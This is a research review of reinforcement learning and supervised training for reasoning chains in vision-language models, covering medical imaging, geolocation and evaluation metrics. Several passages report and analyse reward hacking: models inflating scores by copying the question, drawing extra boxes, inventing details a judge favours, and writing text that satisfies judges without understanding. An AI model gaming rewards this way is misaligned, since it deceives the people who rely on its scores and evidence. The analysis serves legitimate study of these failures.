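Outcome rewards don't always damage reasoning. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. In ReasoningGym, CIR and SR improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

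Yu and colleagues propose two remedies, one of which is a small amount of SFT before reinforcement learning. For eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero, they had OpenAI's o3-mini write worked solutions, then trained the 3-billion-parameter model on the reasoning but not the answers. The table gives approximate values at the end of the reinforcement learning that followed.

| Worked solutions | CIR | SR |
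|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the worked solutions and reached 50–63% with larger numbers of them.

The other remedy, which needs no worked solutions, adds SR or CIR to the outcome reward with equal weight. Raising one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. Because a model could inflate its SR by copying the question into its chain, Yu and colleagues also tried a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. They had the resources to repeat the experiment only for CIR. Neither reward reliably helped on tasks where the model started with almost no correct answers.

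### How far this carries over to images

CIR can be measured in a VLM with little change to the method, by keeping the image, cutting the reasoning chain, and checking whether the answer changes. Low values seem at least as likely as in text-only models, because a VLM can often recognise a country or an enlarged heart from the image without writing out any reasoning.

SR is harder to transfer to photographs. A puzzle's question contains all the facts, so a second model can follow the steps from there, but the facts in a photograph are in the pixels, and the second model sees only text. It would therefore rate a chain that mentions an invented sign reading "Zolotonosha", which clearly points to Ukraine, as more sufficient than an accurate description of concrete poles. Used alone as a reward, SR could encourage hallucinations, so images need an additional check that the evidence is in the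 image.

In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between answers and reasoning in a VLM. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT and then GRPO on questions about where things are in photographs. Average accuracy was 65.2%, one percentage point above the original model. But 26.1% of the chains contradicted the answer that followed them, and more than a quarter of the statements about the image were wrong. In one case the chain concluded that the answer was a lamp, but the model answered "box".

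The case for starting from good chains also seems to hold for images. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) describes a warm start on chains that a VLM has checked for dependence on visual evidence, and warns that a poor start encourages shortcuts when only the final answer earns a reward. It is less clear how many chains this takes. A model can learn how to rotate a matrix from 64 worked solutions, but it would need more than 64 street scenes to learn what utility poles look like around the world.

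### Rewarding the evidence

A more direct approach is to score the chain itself. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoloGeo*, did this to stop geolocation models from trusting a single landmark, such as a copy of the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,500 machine-written chains, then ran GRPO on another 28,500 images. The model draws boxes around several clues, describes each one, combines them and names a city and country. Its reward is

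$$r = R_{\text{format}} + 1.2\,R_{\text{geo}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{box}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{reason}}.$$

$R_{\text{geo}}$ is 1 for the right city and country, 0.2 for the country alone and 0 for the wrong country. $R_{\text{box}}$ is the share of annotated boxes that the model's boxes match closely. Extra boxes don't lower this reward, so the model could raise it by drawing more of them. Kancheti and colleagues avoid this in their box reward by dividing by the number of annotated boxes or the number of predicted boxes, whichever is larger.

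$R_{\text{reason}}$ comes from a larger VLM, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which receives the image and the chain. Its prompt tells it to answer "yes" only if the described attributes match the contents of the boxes, the reasoning is coherent and doesn't rest on one clue when others are available, and the answer names a specific place. The prompt also tells it not to judge whether the place is correct. $R_{\text{reason}}$ is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

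Leaving the location out is a good idea, because it stops the reward model from accepting a false description just because the answer is right. Requiring a specific place is a weaker choice, because GeoRC's experts may conclude that a scene could be in any of several countries, and a chain that ended that way would fail here. The weights also still favour a lucky guess, since naming the right city rather than only the right country adds 0.96 to the reward, nearly twice what perfect reasoning can add.

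Zhou and colleagues removed one reward at a time and counted how many of the 237 photographs in the IM2GPS benchmark the model placed within 25 km of where they were taken. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Training | Within 25 km | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 40.9% | 97 |
| All rewards | 47.3% | 112 |
| Without the reasoning reward | 46.0% | 109 |
| Without the box reward | 43.0% | 102 |
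| Without the location reward | 41.4% | 98 |

The reasoning reward made a difference of three photographs, which could easily be chance. The bigger limitation is that the comparison measures only location accuracy. Anyone who wants checkable evidence would need to know whether the descriptions became more accurate, which a reward could achieve without changing any of the guessed locations.

The gain from the full training was clearer on 3,000 images with misleading landmarks, where the score rose from 20.0% after SFT to 27.3%. GPT-4o scored 30.5% without this training.

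### Scoring each step

HoloGeo's reward model gives one score to the whole chain, so a false detail lowers the reward for the true ones beside it. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) trains a 38-billion-parameter model to score each step separately. It labels 200,000 example chains in two ways. For half, a VLM continues the chain 16 times from a given step, and the more continuations reach the right answer, the higher the step scores. For the other half, GPT-4o rates each step as good, neutral or bad.

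The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM with GRPO on questions about science, mathematics and charts. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 57.8% after SFT, 61.2% with outcome rewards and 63.0% with scores for both steps and answers. When they used the scores to pick one of 16 outputs, a mixture of step and answer scores beat either alone, and they chose a weight of 20% for the steps. In a related experiment with another training method, rewarding only the answer made chains steadily longer, while the step scores made them shorter at first.

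The first labelling method rewards steps that help reach the correct answer, even if those steps are false. If a VLM usually answers "Ukraine" correctly after inventing a Ukrainian sign, the invented sign gets a high score. GPT-4o's ratings can catch this, but only if GPT-4o detects that the sign isn't in the image.

### When the judge is wrong

On new questions, Chen and colleagues' scoring model matched the step labels 87.3% of the time. If its errors were independent, about half of all five-step chains would contain at least one wrongly scored step. Models produced the labels, so the match with a careful human's labels could be lower.

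As with errors in synthetic chains, a judge's random mistakes mostly cancel out, but consistent ones don't. For example, if a judge tends to accept descriptions of faint lettering that it can't read, outputs that mention such lettering will score a little higher than others in their group, and the model will learn to mention it more often.

GRPO can greatly amplify a small bias of this kind. Suppose four outputs all name the right city and differ only in the judge's score, which is 0.60 for three of them and 0.61 for the one with invented lettering. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the advantages are −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the fourth. A gap of 0.3 would give the same advantages. Lowering the judge's weight in HoloGeo's formula wouldn't help in such a group, because the division cancels the weight too.

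Researchers have seen models exploit such weaknesses. *VAGEN* (2025) reports that VLM agents rewarded for describing their surroundings sometimes wrote text that satisfied the judge without showing understanding. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards based on keywords in the evidence created new shortcuts, whereas rewards based on whether the evidence's meaning matched the image reduced reward hacking. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), scoring individual steps doesn't eliminate reward hacking, since a model can learn to make each step look sound.

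The effect of the judge's mistakes also depends on how its score enters the reward. *SAIL-RL* (2025) multiplies the scores for reasoning and answer, so a right answer with bad reasoning receives almost no reward. This avoids rewarding lucky guesses, but if the judge wrongly rejects a sound chain, the model loses the reward for a correct answer. When Kancheti and colleagues tried multiplying the scores, both accuracy and reasoning got worse. Adding them made chains more consistent but reduced accuracy.

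Their own method sets a minimum for each quality instead. One judge checks whether the chain leads to the answer, another checks each sentence against the image, and a formula compares the boxes. Each score gets its own advantage, with a weight $\lambda$ that changes after every batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(\tau - \bar{c}),$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the batch's average score, $\tau$ the required minimum and $\eta$ the step size, with $\lambda$ kept between zero and a fixed maximum. The two judges' scores count only for correct answers, since the model could otherwise satisfy them with well-described wrong ones. The share of chains that contradict their answers fell from 24.5% to 1.7%, the score for accurate statements rose by 13%, and accuracy was higher than with ordinary GRPO.

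Kancheti and colleagues assess chains with the same kinds of score they use in training, so part of the improvement may come from text that the judges happen to score highly. The minimum for the average score offers some protection, because $\lambda$ starts to fall once the average passes it, and the model then gains less and less from raising its score further.

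## What expert chains add over answer-only labels

An expert needs minutes to write a reasoning chain but often only seconds to give an answer, and many image collections already include the answers. To find out what the extra time buys, a developer can train the same model three times on the same images with the same training budget: on answer-only labels, on synthetic chains and on expert chains. If $A$ is the accuracy after each kind of training, then

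$$A_{\text{expert}} - A_{\text{label}} = (A_{\text{synthetic}} - A_{\text{label}}) + (A_{\text{expert}} - A_{\text{synthetic}}).$$

The first bracket is the gain from chains of any origin, and the second is the extra gain from having experts write them. Besides any gain in accuracy, chains give users evidence to check, which an answer-only model doesn't provide. But if training on chains lowers accuracy, users get that evidence along with more wrong answers.

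### The S-Chain comparison

Le-Duc and colleagues ran all three versions on S-Chain, their dataset of brain MRI slices with reasoning chains made by three doctors. For the synthetic version, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each image with its question and correct diagnosis, and had it produce the boxes, descriptions and grades. The table shows the percentage of the 1,542 test slices that each model diagnosed correctly. ExGra-Med, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma are medical VLMs, and the other two are general-purpose.

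| Model | Answer-only labels | Expert chains | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExGra-Med | 49.4 | 60.4 | 11.0 |
| LLaVA-Med | 46.8 | 55.7 | 8.9 |
| MedGemma | 45.9 | 59.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50.5 | 55.0 | 4.5 |
| InternVL2.5 | 50.5 | 53.4 | 2.9 |

All five models improved. Le-Duc and colleagues summarize the gain as 10–15%, but only two of the models' gains fall in that range. For comparison, always answering "no dementia" would score 36%.

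Le-Duc and colleagues report that expert chains improved the medical models by 4–5 points more than GPT-4.1's chains did. If that holds for ExGra-Med, 6 or 7 points of its 11-point gain came from training on chains at all, and the other 4 or 5 came from using the doctors' chains instead of GPT-4.1's.

GPT-4.1 was also a fairly weak baseline. Its prompt described the task as "dementia-related medical homework" and included questions about a "disease area" and a "lesion", although Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain gradually and leaves no single lesion. For one slice, GPT-4.1 described a mass pressing on the left frontal region, while the doctors had noted only a widened cleft beside the hippocampus. Developers could probably get better synthetic chains from a medical VLM given a few expert examples, so the 4–5 points may overstate what the doctors added.

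The expert chains most clearly improve the models' boxes. ExGra-Med's mean overlap with the doctors' boxes was 4.3% after training on GPT-4.1's chains and 25.3% after training on the doctors' own. LLaVA-Med's rose from 4.2% to 23.3%. Even with the doctors' chains, ExGra-Med locates the right regions only roughly. If its boxes are the same size as the doctors', about 60% of their area falls outside the doctors' boxes, compared with 92% after training on GPT-4.1's chains.

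### Nine patients and uneven training

If the 1,542 test slices were independent, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% would be 1.3 points, and a gain of 11 points would be beyond doubt. But they come from only nine patients, so a model tends to get many of them right or wrong together. A standard correction for such clusters is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of slices, $m$ the number per patient and $\rho$ the correlation between results on slices of the same patient. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the test is worth about 86 independent slices and the standard error is 5.4 points. If $\rho$ is 0.5, it is worth 18 slices and the standard error is 12 points. The difference between two models is usually steadier than this, because both see the same patients. Still, ExGra-Med's 11 points amount to 170 slices, almost exactly what one patient contributes.

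Five models improved, so the gain is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. This is weaker evidence that the gain would extend to new patients, because all five models were tested on the same nine. Results for each patient would help. If chains made no difference and each patient's score were equally likely to rise or fall, there would be only about a 2% chance of improvement in at least eight of the nine.

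The mix of diagnoses also differs between training and testing. Moderate dementia accounts for 13% of the training slices and 36% of the test slices, so a model trained on diagnoses alone learns too low a base rate for it. Chains may help, because they give the model grades it can use to reach the diagnosis. A developer could also give the moderate cases more weight in answer-only training, which requires no new annotation.

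Le-Duc and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on the expert chains for six passes through the data, but on the answer-only labels for three passes and at one fifth of the learning rate. The model's 4.5-point gain with the chains could therefore come from the extra passes and higher learning rate.

In another experiment, they added five passages from the medical literature to the model's input, using the same pool of passages for every slice. These passages can describe what to look for, but they contain no information about the patient. Adding them raised the accuracy of the answer-only models by 0.9 to 4.0 points. Qwen2.5-VL gained 3.8 points, nearly as much as it gained from the doctors' chains, and its F1 score rose from 45.6 to 54.2, compared with 49.4 with the chains. The chains therefore helped the two general-purpose models about as much as a few passages of background text can.

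Noise may also explain why ExGra-Med scored five points lower when trained on the doctors' chains without the boxes than when trained on the diagnoses alone. A doctor's description seems unlikely to hurt performance, and nine patients could easily produce a difference of that size by chance.

### What the 99% shows

ExGra-Med reached 99% when Le-Duc and colleagues supplied the doctors' boxes and descriptions at test time. They conclude that the diagnosis becomes almost trivial once the chain is accurate. The score could mean that the model reasons well from good evidence, or that the descriptions nearly state the diagnosis.

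The printed examples favour the second explanation. In the slice where GPT-4.1 described a mass, the doctors wrote that there was no atrophy and "only widening of choroid fissure". On the Scheltens scale, mild widening of this fissure alone is grade 1, which isn't considered abnormal at any age. A reader can therefore get from the doctors' sentence to "no dementia" by doing little more than looking up the grade.

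Even looking it up shouldn't work 99% of the time if the labels came purely from clinical tests, because some people with shrunken brains function well. The descriptions and the labels probably influenced each other. The scans came with a diagnosis for each patient, so the doctors may have known the diagnosis when they wrote the descriptions. Up to six of the 64 patients also have different labels on different slices, and those labels must reflect how each slice looks.

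A simple test would be to give the descriptions to a language model without the images. If it also reached 99%, the final step would involve no visual reasoning.

Descriptions that nearly state the label can still be useful for training, because grades on three scales for each side of the brain give more information than a single label chosen from three diagnoses. But a developer might get most of that benefit from the grades alone, which take a doctor less time than drawing boxes and writing notes.

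### A larger test with synthetic chains

Dukre and colleagues trained one copy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on answers alone and another, for the same number of steps, on synthetic chains from MedChain followed by the answers. Each of the 9,630 test questions shows several scans and asks for a box around something, such as a nodule that is new since the last scan. Mean overlap with the correct box was 71.4% after training on answers alone and 75.0% after training with chains. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 3.1 to 4.0 points, which accounts for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

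Dukre and colleagues also tested the chain-trained model by making it give the box without a chain and, separately, by inserting a chain from a different task and having it continue from there.

| What the model has to find | Answer-only training | Chain training | Same model, no chain | Same model, wrong chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change between aligned scans | 66.8 | 82.9 | 82.2 | 65.2 |
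| A change between unaligned scans | 66.6 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 80.2 |
| The same object in another slice | 58.3 | 64.8 | 55.3 | 46.7 |
| The same structure in another type of scan | 80.8 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 65.8 |
| The same finding, given a cut-out of it | 69.0 | 70.6 | 69.4 | 65.1 |
| The same structure from another angle | 56.2 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 39.6 |
| The place a small patch came from | 92.7 | 90.2 | 87.6 | 86.0 |
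| A region described in words | 72.9 | 69.7 | 66.4 | 56.9 |
| All questions | 71.4 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 62.8 |

Chains helped most on the two tasks that involve finding changes, where the model has to compare two scans before placing a box. The average gain on the remaining 7,630 questions is only about half a point.

The answer-only model was unusually weak on these tasks. MedSeq-Grounder, an older 7-billion-parameter model also trained without chains, scores 83.3% and 83.7% on them. If the answer-only Qwen model had done as well, the overall advantage of chains would shrink to less than 0.1 points. Dukre and colleagues acknowledge the weak baseline and list differences in batch size, optimizer and choice of final checkpoint, any of which could have held the answer-only model back. They also continued MedSeq-Grounder's training on MedChain, which raised its overall score from 72.6% to 75.7%.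 This is some evidence for chains, but they had no answer-only continuation to compare it with, so more training of any kind might have done the same.

On the two change tasks, the chain-trained model kept nearly all of its advantage over the answer-only model when it skipped the chain (see the "no chain" column). Training on chains evidently changed how the model processes the scans, and writing one out at test time added little. On object tracking, however, the chain-trained model did worse than the answer-only model when it skipped the chain, so it may use the text to carry information from slice to slice.

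Wrong chains reduced the average by 12 points, which Dukre and colleagues take as evidence that the model depends on the content of its chain. It does, but a model can depend on a chain without benefiting from it. *See2Think* (2026) makes this distinction for models that produce images as intermediate steps, where a correct step may bring little gain even though corrupting it does measurable harm. For example, with regions described in words, chain training lowered the score by 3 points compared with answer-only training, and a wrong chain then lowered it by another 13.

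### When labels matter more than explanations

In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on text, with repeated training runs and several model sizes. Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo model wrote about 250,000 chains for 34 Chinese datasets, covering tasks such as identifying a text's topic or its stance on an issue. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five kinds of task.

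| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Chain, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then chain | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Label and chain as separate targets, with separate losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Combining the chain and the label in one target lowered accuracy at every model size, whichever came first. Only training with separate losses for the chain and the label, much like those Perek and colleagues used for VLMs, consistently beat training on labels alone. With separate losses, the larger models gained less than half a point, and they answered without writing a chain.

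To find out why chains lowered accuracy, annotators examined cases that the 7-billion-parameter model got right without a chain but wrong with one. In most of them, the model had misread part of the text rather than reasoned badly. The tasks often depend on one key phrase, and a chain that discusses the whole text has more chances for error. The same problem could arise if a chest X-ray chain covers every region when the question concerns only the heart.

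Chains did help on tasks the models hadn't trained on. With separate losses, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 89.4% on stance detection, compared with 87.0% after label-only training, and the smallest model's score on linguistic questions rose from 26.9% to 41.1%. A developer who tests only on familiar tasks may underestimate what chains add. The results above don't establish whether expert chains would help a VLM in the same way, for example with X-rays from a new hospital or streets in a country it has rarely seen.

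### Why studies of VLMs disagree

The kind of question explains much of the disagreement between studies. *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* includes an answer-only version of the training described earlier. It compares a model trained on short answers, which answers directly, with one trained on GPT-4o's chains for the same questions, which writes a chain before answering. The chain model averaged 73.2% and the answer-only model 71.1%, but the difference clearly depended on the kind of question.

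| Questions about | Short answers | Chains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 73.7 | 82.2 | +8.5 |
| Mathematics with images | 43.2 | 49.2 | +6.0 |
| Infographics | 45.4 | 49.7 | +4.3 |
| Documents | 78.0 | 81.2 | +3.2 |
| School science | 91.5 | 91.3 | −0.2 |
| Everyday knowledge | 86.4 | 85.1 | −1.3 |
| Science diagrams | 78.8 | 77.0 | −1.8 |
| Text in photographs | 71.9 | 69.9 | −2.0 |

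Chains helped most on tasks where the model has to read several values and calculate with them. They did slightly worse than answer-only labels on tasks where looking carefully at the image is often enough. The gain in mathematics is less certain because the chain data also included 16,000 additional mathematics problems.

Explicit reasoning can also lower performance on visual perception tasks. In *Perception-R1* (2025), adding it to both training and testing lowered the results on all four perception tasks. *Learning to Group and Order* (2026) reports that asking Qwen2.5-VL to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on vision benchmarks, with a larger drop for the 3-billion-parameter version than for the 7-billion one. The effect also depends on the quality of the chains and how well they fit the task. According to *LongPerceptualThoughts* (2025), fine-tuning on other reasoning datasets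 often made a VLM worse at visual tasks, but fine-tuning on chains written for such tasks improved it by 1.5 points, or by 3.4 points with added pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

Medical questions usually depend on perception. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five medical benchmarks, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Direct answers were more accurate in 34 of the 35 model-benchmark pairs. The average loss from reasoning ranged from 1.4 points for xAI's Grok 4 Fast to 14.3 for the medical model Hulu-Med. Lingshu lost 8.5 points, even though its training had included synthetic reasoning chains.

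These experiments change the prompt, not the training data, so they don't show what training on expert chains would do. They do suggest why chains can fail. A model that reasons before answering has to describe a faint shadow in words, and if the description is wrong, the rest of the chain builds on the error. A model that answers directly can use the image without this step. When Wu and colleagues blurred the images, accuracy fell faster with reasoning than without.

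Wu and colleagues then supplied the correct region and a good description for questions from one benchmark, SLAKE. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 66.2% to 84.5% with reasoning and from 71.9% to 84.4% without it. Two other models also scored almost the same with and without reasoning, while Hulu-Med still did better without it. Wu and colleagues describe the three near-equal results as a reversal in favour of reasoning, but the differences are only 0.1 to 0.2 points. As in S-Chain, accurate descriptions removed most of the errors, and these descriptions may have contained much of the answer.

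Some of the accuracy advantage of direct answers over reasoned ones probably comes from guessing the most likely answer to the question, since direct answers remained more accurate even when Wu and colleagues removed the image. A developer should compare the two approaches on questions that a model can't answer without the image.

S-Chain falls partly on both sides. Its chains improved results on a task that relies on subtle visual differences, but they also break the diagnosis into steps that doctors use, which are finding the structure, grading it and applying a threshold. How much chains help with geolocation probably varies by scene. A chain should help more with Casapu's Malaysian street, where several weak clues must be combined, than with a road where one bollard identifies the country.

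### The missing controls

Three further experiments would show more clearly what expert chains contribute.

The most informative experiment would shuffle whole chains between images with the same diagnosis. Each image would keep a correct label and have a fluent chain written by a doctor, but about another patient's brain. If a model learned as much from these chains as from the original ones, its gain would come from medical vocabulary and typical patterns rather than from evidence in the image. Le-Duc and colleagues shuffled only the boxes, and Dukre and colleagues swapped chains only at test time. Singh and colleagues replaced the explanations in training, but with unrelated text, which is much easier to outperform than a plausible chain for the wrong patient.

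A second control would equalise the amount of text by pairing each answer with a passage that is as long as the expert chain but needs no expertise, such as a description of the scan's orientation and brightness. It would be best to tune the learning rate and number of passes separately for each version. In the comparison on charts and documents, chains typically have about 100 tokens and direct answers fewer than five, so the chain model had at least 20 times as much text to predict for each image. Training 20 times longer on the answers wouldn't be a fair correction, because a model would soon memorise them.

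The data for a much larger test of this kind now exist. *CheXthought* (2026) presents 103,592 chains that experts spoke while reading 50,312 chest X-rays, along with a record of where they were looking. It trains models on human chains, on synthetic chains and on reports alone. The reports-only model is a strong baseline because a report already contains a radiologist's findings, but measuring the full gain from expert chains would still require a model trained only on answers.

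The last control would spend the same amount of doctors' time on answer-only labels. Le-Duc and colleagues estimate that their doctors spent 600 hours on the chains. If a doctor needs 30 seconds to give only a diagnosis, 600 hours would produce 72,000 labels, about six times the size of the dataset. Labeling more slices from the same patients would add little, but labeling new patients could add a lot. Le-Duc and colleagues count 461 people in the public collection they used, and S-Chain includes 64 of them. The collection's records already include dementia ratings, so some of the new labels would take no extra work from doctors. The answer-only models were trained on the same 55 patients as the chain models. That is the right comparison for isolating the effect of the chains, but a hospital deciding how to spend its doctors' time would want to know how an answer-only model does after training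 on several hundred patients.

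## Scoring a model's chain against an expert's

A model can become more accurate without citing better evidence, so its reasoning chains need a separate score. GeoRC's score measures how closely a model's chain agrees with one that a champion wrote about the same scene. A high score means that the two chains mention the same things, which is usually a sign that those things are in the photograph. The scorer doesn't use the photograph, so confirming this takes another test.

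### Precision, recall and F1

Talreja and colleagues use Qwen3-4B, a small text-only language model, as the judge. It receives the whole expert chain and one statement from the candidate chain (the chain under test), and rates from 0 to 100 how well the expert chain supports that statement. Precision is the average over all the candidate's statements. The judge then rates each expert statement against the whole candidate chain, and the average of those ratings is the recall. If $s$ is the judge's rating, $c_1$ to $c_n$ are the statements of candidate chain $C$, and $e_1$ to $e_m$ are those of expert chain $E$, then

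$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(c_i, E), \qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s(e_j, C), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the judge rates four candidate statements 80, 60, 0 and 20, and three expert statements 90, 60 and 30. Precision is 160/4 = 40, recall is 180/3 = 60, and F1 is 4,800/100 = 48. F1 is closer to the lower of the two values. If a chain with a single safe statement had a precision of 90 and a recall of 10, its F1 would be only 18.

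Under the judge's prompt, two statements earn points only if they use the same type of evidence, such as vegetation or infrastructure, and only a close paraphrase earns 100. Naming the same country does not earn any points.

A graded example in the Georgia Tech slides was scored more leniently than these rules suggest. It compares chains by Gemini 3 and Joshua Diao for a jungle road in Malaysia. Gemini's seven statements received between 0.60 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a precision of 0.785. Recall was 0.68 and F1 0.729. Some of the matches are close, such as a species of fern on the roadside in Gemini's chain and weeds shaped like a fan in Diao's. But Gemini's chain also includes a trapezoidal concrete drainage ditch, which Diao doesn't mention, and that statement must have received at least 0.60. The chains end on opposite sides of the Malay Peninsula, Gemini's on Penang Island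 and Diao's near Terengganu.

### Why not count shared words?

Other geolocation projects have used simpler metrics. According to Talreja and colleagues, NAVIG used ROUGE, GeoExplain used ROUGE and BERTScore, and GRE30K used BERTScore among other measures. BLEU is another common choice.

BLEU comes from machine translation. It counts how many of the candidate's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference text, and penalises candidates that are shorter than the reference. ROUGE comes from summarisation and mainly measures how much of the reference reappears in the candidate. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that reflects its meaning in context, matches each word with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities.

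Scores based on shared words can rank a wrong description of geographic evidence above a correct one. Suppose an expert writes "The poles are square and made of concrete." One model writes "The poles are round and made of wood", which contradicts both details but shares six of the eight words, for a ROUGE score of 75% on single words. Another writes "Square concrete posts line the road", which agrees with the expert but scores only 43%. On two-word sequences, which BLEU also counts, the wrong description shares four of seven with the expert's, while the correct one shares none. BERTScore can match "posts" with "poles", but it can also match "round" with "square", whose vectors tend to be similar because people use the two words in similar sentences.

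Talreja and colleagues object that nobody had calibrated these metrics against human grades for this task. They didn't do so either, but they tested a key-phrase method related to BERTScore. A language model reduces each statement to between one and three short phrases, another model turns the phrases into vectors, and a program compares the vectors. The method's scores agreed with human grades almost as well as the judge's did, so comparing vectors may work reasonably well when each vector represents a single detail.

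Song and colleagues had a language model rate chains against those of their three enthusiasts. Each chain received an overall similarity score, plus marks from 0 to 5 for how completely it covered the reference's clues, how accurately it described them, whether its conclusions followed from them, and whether it was coherent. All seven systems scored lowest on completeness. Song and colleagues' own prompting method, which runs on GPT-4o, got the best marks. Talreja and colleagues note that GPT-4o was also the judge, so it may have given higher marks to text like its own.

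### How well the judge agrees with people

To validate their judge, Talreja and colleagues had the three players grade chains they hadn't written. The comparison covers 75 scenes with three candidate chains each: one by another expert, one by a VLM, and one by a language model that knew the location but had no image. Casapu's chain was always the reference. The table gives the average difference from the human F1 score, in points, and the rank correlation with human grading, which is 1 when two methods put all the chains in the same order.

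| | Judge, one statement at a time | Key phrases | Judge with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on expert chains | 12.1 | 12.7 | 17.0 |
| Error on VLM chains | 12.1 | 12.8 | 24.0 |
| Error on chains written without the image | 11.6 | 14.0 | 15.7 |
| Rank correlation | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

An error of 12 points is large for a single chain. If one chain scores 45 and another 38, a human grader might well prefer the second. Averaging over many chains makes the random error much smaller. An average error of 12 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15, so over 800 comparisons the random error in the mean is 15/√800, or about half a point. Averaging doesn't help if the judge systematically favours one model's way of writing. The judge had no overall bias across the 225 pairs, but it could still score some kinds of chain too high and others too low.

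The correlation of 0.67 may also overstate how good the judge is. If Talreja and colleagues calculated it over all three kinds of candidate together, it partly reflects the judge's ability to tell experts' chains from those written without an image, which is easier than ranking two VLMs. The human graders agreed with each other fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.79 for F1, where 1 is perfect agreement.

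### Why seeing the image didn't help

Talreja and colleagues expected a judge with access to the photograph to catch more hallucinations. They had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL use the photograph to label each candidate statement true or false, then multiplied precision by the share labeled true. The resulting score agreed less with human grading, especially on VLM chains. They don't explain why, but their procedure suggests several reasons.

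Multiplying precision by the fraction of true statements counts the same mistake twice. Suppose a chain has two true statements, each rated 80, and two invented ones, each rated 0 because the expert mentions nothing similar. Precision, the average rating, is 40. Since half the statements are false, the multiplication lowers the score to 20 for the same two errors.

The image-based version also saved computing time by asking the text judge for precision and recall in a single request. Talreja and colleagues had found earlier that scoring whole chains at once deviated from human grading, so this shortcut may account for much of the loss. The players were also instructed to grade how well one chain supports another, not whether its statements are true. A judge that spotted every hallucination would therefore disagree with them whenever an invented detail matched the expert's chain. The poor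 result is a reason not to use this procedure, but it doesn't show that using the image is useless.

### Champions and models

The table gives the text-only judge's scores and how often each candidate named the right country. F1 is an average over individual chains, so it can't be recalculated from the other two columns.

| Candidate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
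| Another expert | 53.2 | 61.8 | 53.9 | 90.0–97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1 | 43.4 | 42.3 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.9 | 40.2 | 41.5 | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 | 40.7 | 41.3 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3 | 35.6 | 41.0 | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 51.1 | 38.6 | 40.6 | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 29.1 | 44.2 | 31.6 | 69.4% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 38.2 | 32.8 | 31.2 | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 30.2 | 30.7 | 25.9 | 58.4% |
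| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 35.5 | 22.2 | 23.8 | 64.4% |
| Text model told the location, no image | 33.5 | 17.6 | 18.5 | – |
| The same, but for a different scene | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.4 | – |
| Paraphrase of the expert's chain | 94.5 | 99.0 | 96.5 | – |

Champions score only 54 against each other because they pick different clues, so 54 is a better reference point than 100. A text model given the location scores 18.5 by listing what is typical of the place. GPT-4.1 scores about two thirds of the way from 18.5 to 54, and Qwen3-VL about 15% of the way.

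Gemini 2.5 Pro names the correct country more often than the weakest of the three players, but its chains score 12 points below the players' agreement with each other. GPT-4.1 is much worse than Gemini at naming the country, yet its chains score about the same as Gemini's. A developer can therefore learn little about the quality of a model's evidence from its accuracy alone.

Most of the gap is in recall. When two experts are compared, it is arbitrary which one is treated as the candidate, and swapping them would swap precision and recall, so a model's precision and recall should both be compared with about 57.5. Gemini 3 Pro's precision is above that, but its recall is 22 points below. What it mentions tends to agree with the expert, but it leaves out much of what the expert noticed. However, a model can raise its recall by listing more attributes, even if many are irrelevant. Qwen2.5-VL,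 a small model, has the highest recall of all the VLMs, and Talreja and colleagues note that its chains consist mostly of irrelevant attributes.

Talreja and colleagues conclude that the small open models get little from the image, since they score close to the text model that never saw it. This is a little harsh because the text model received the correct location, whereas Llama got even the country wrong in 42% of scenes, and a chain about the wrong country will rarely match the expert's. A fairer baseline would give the text model Llama's own guess. The baseline score is also uncertain, because the paper's discussion puts it at 27.1, not 18.5. If 27.1 is correct, Llama and Qwen3-VL scored below a model with no image.

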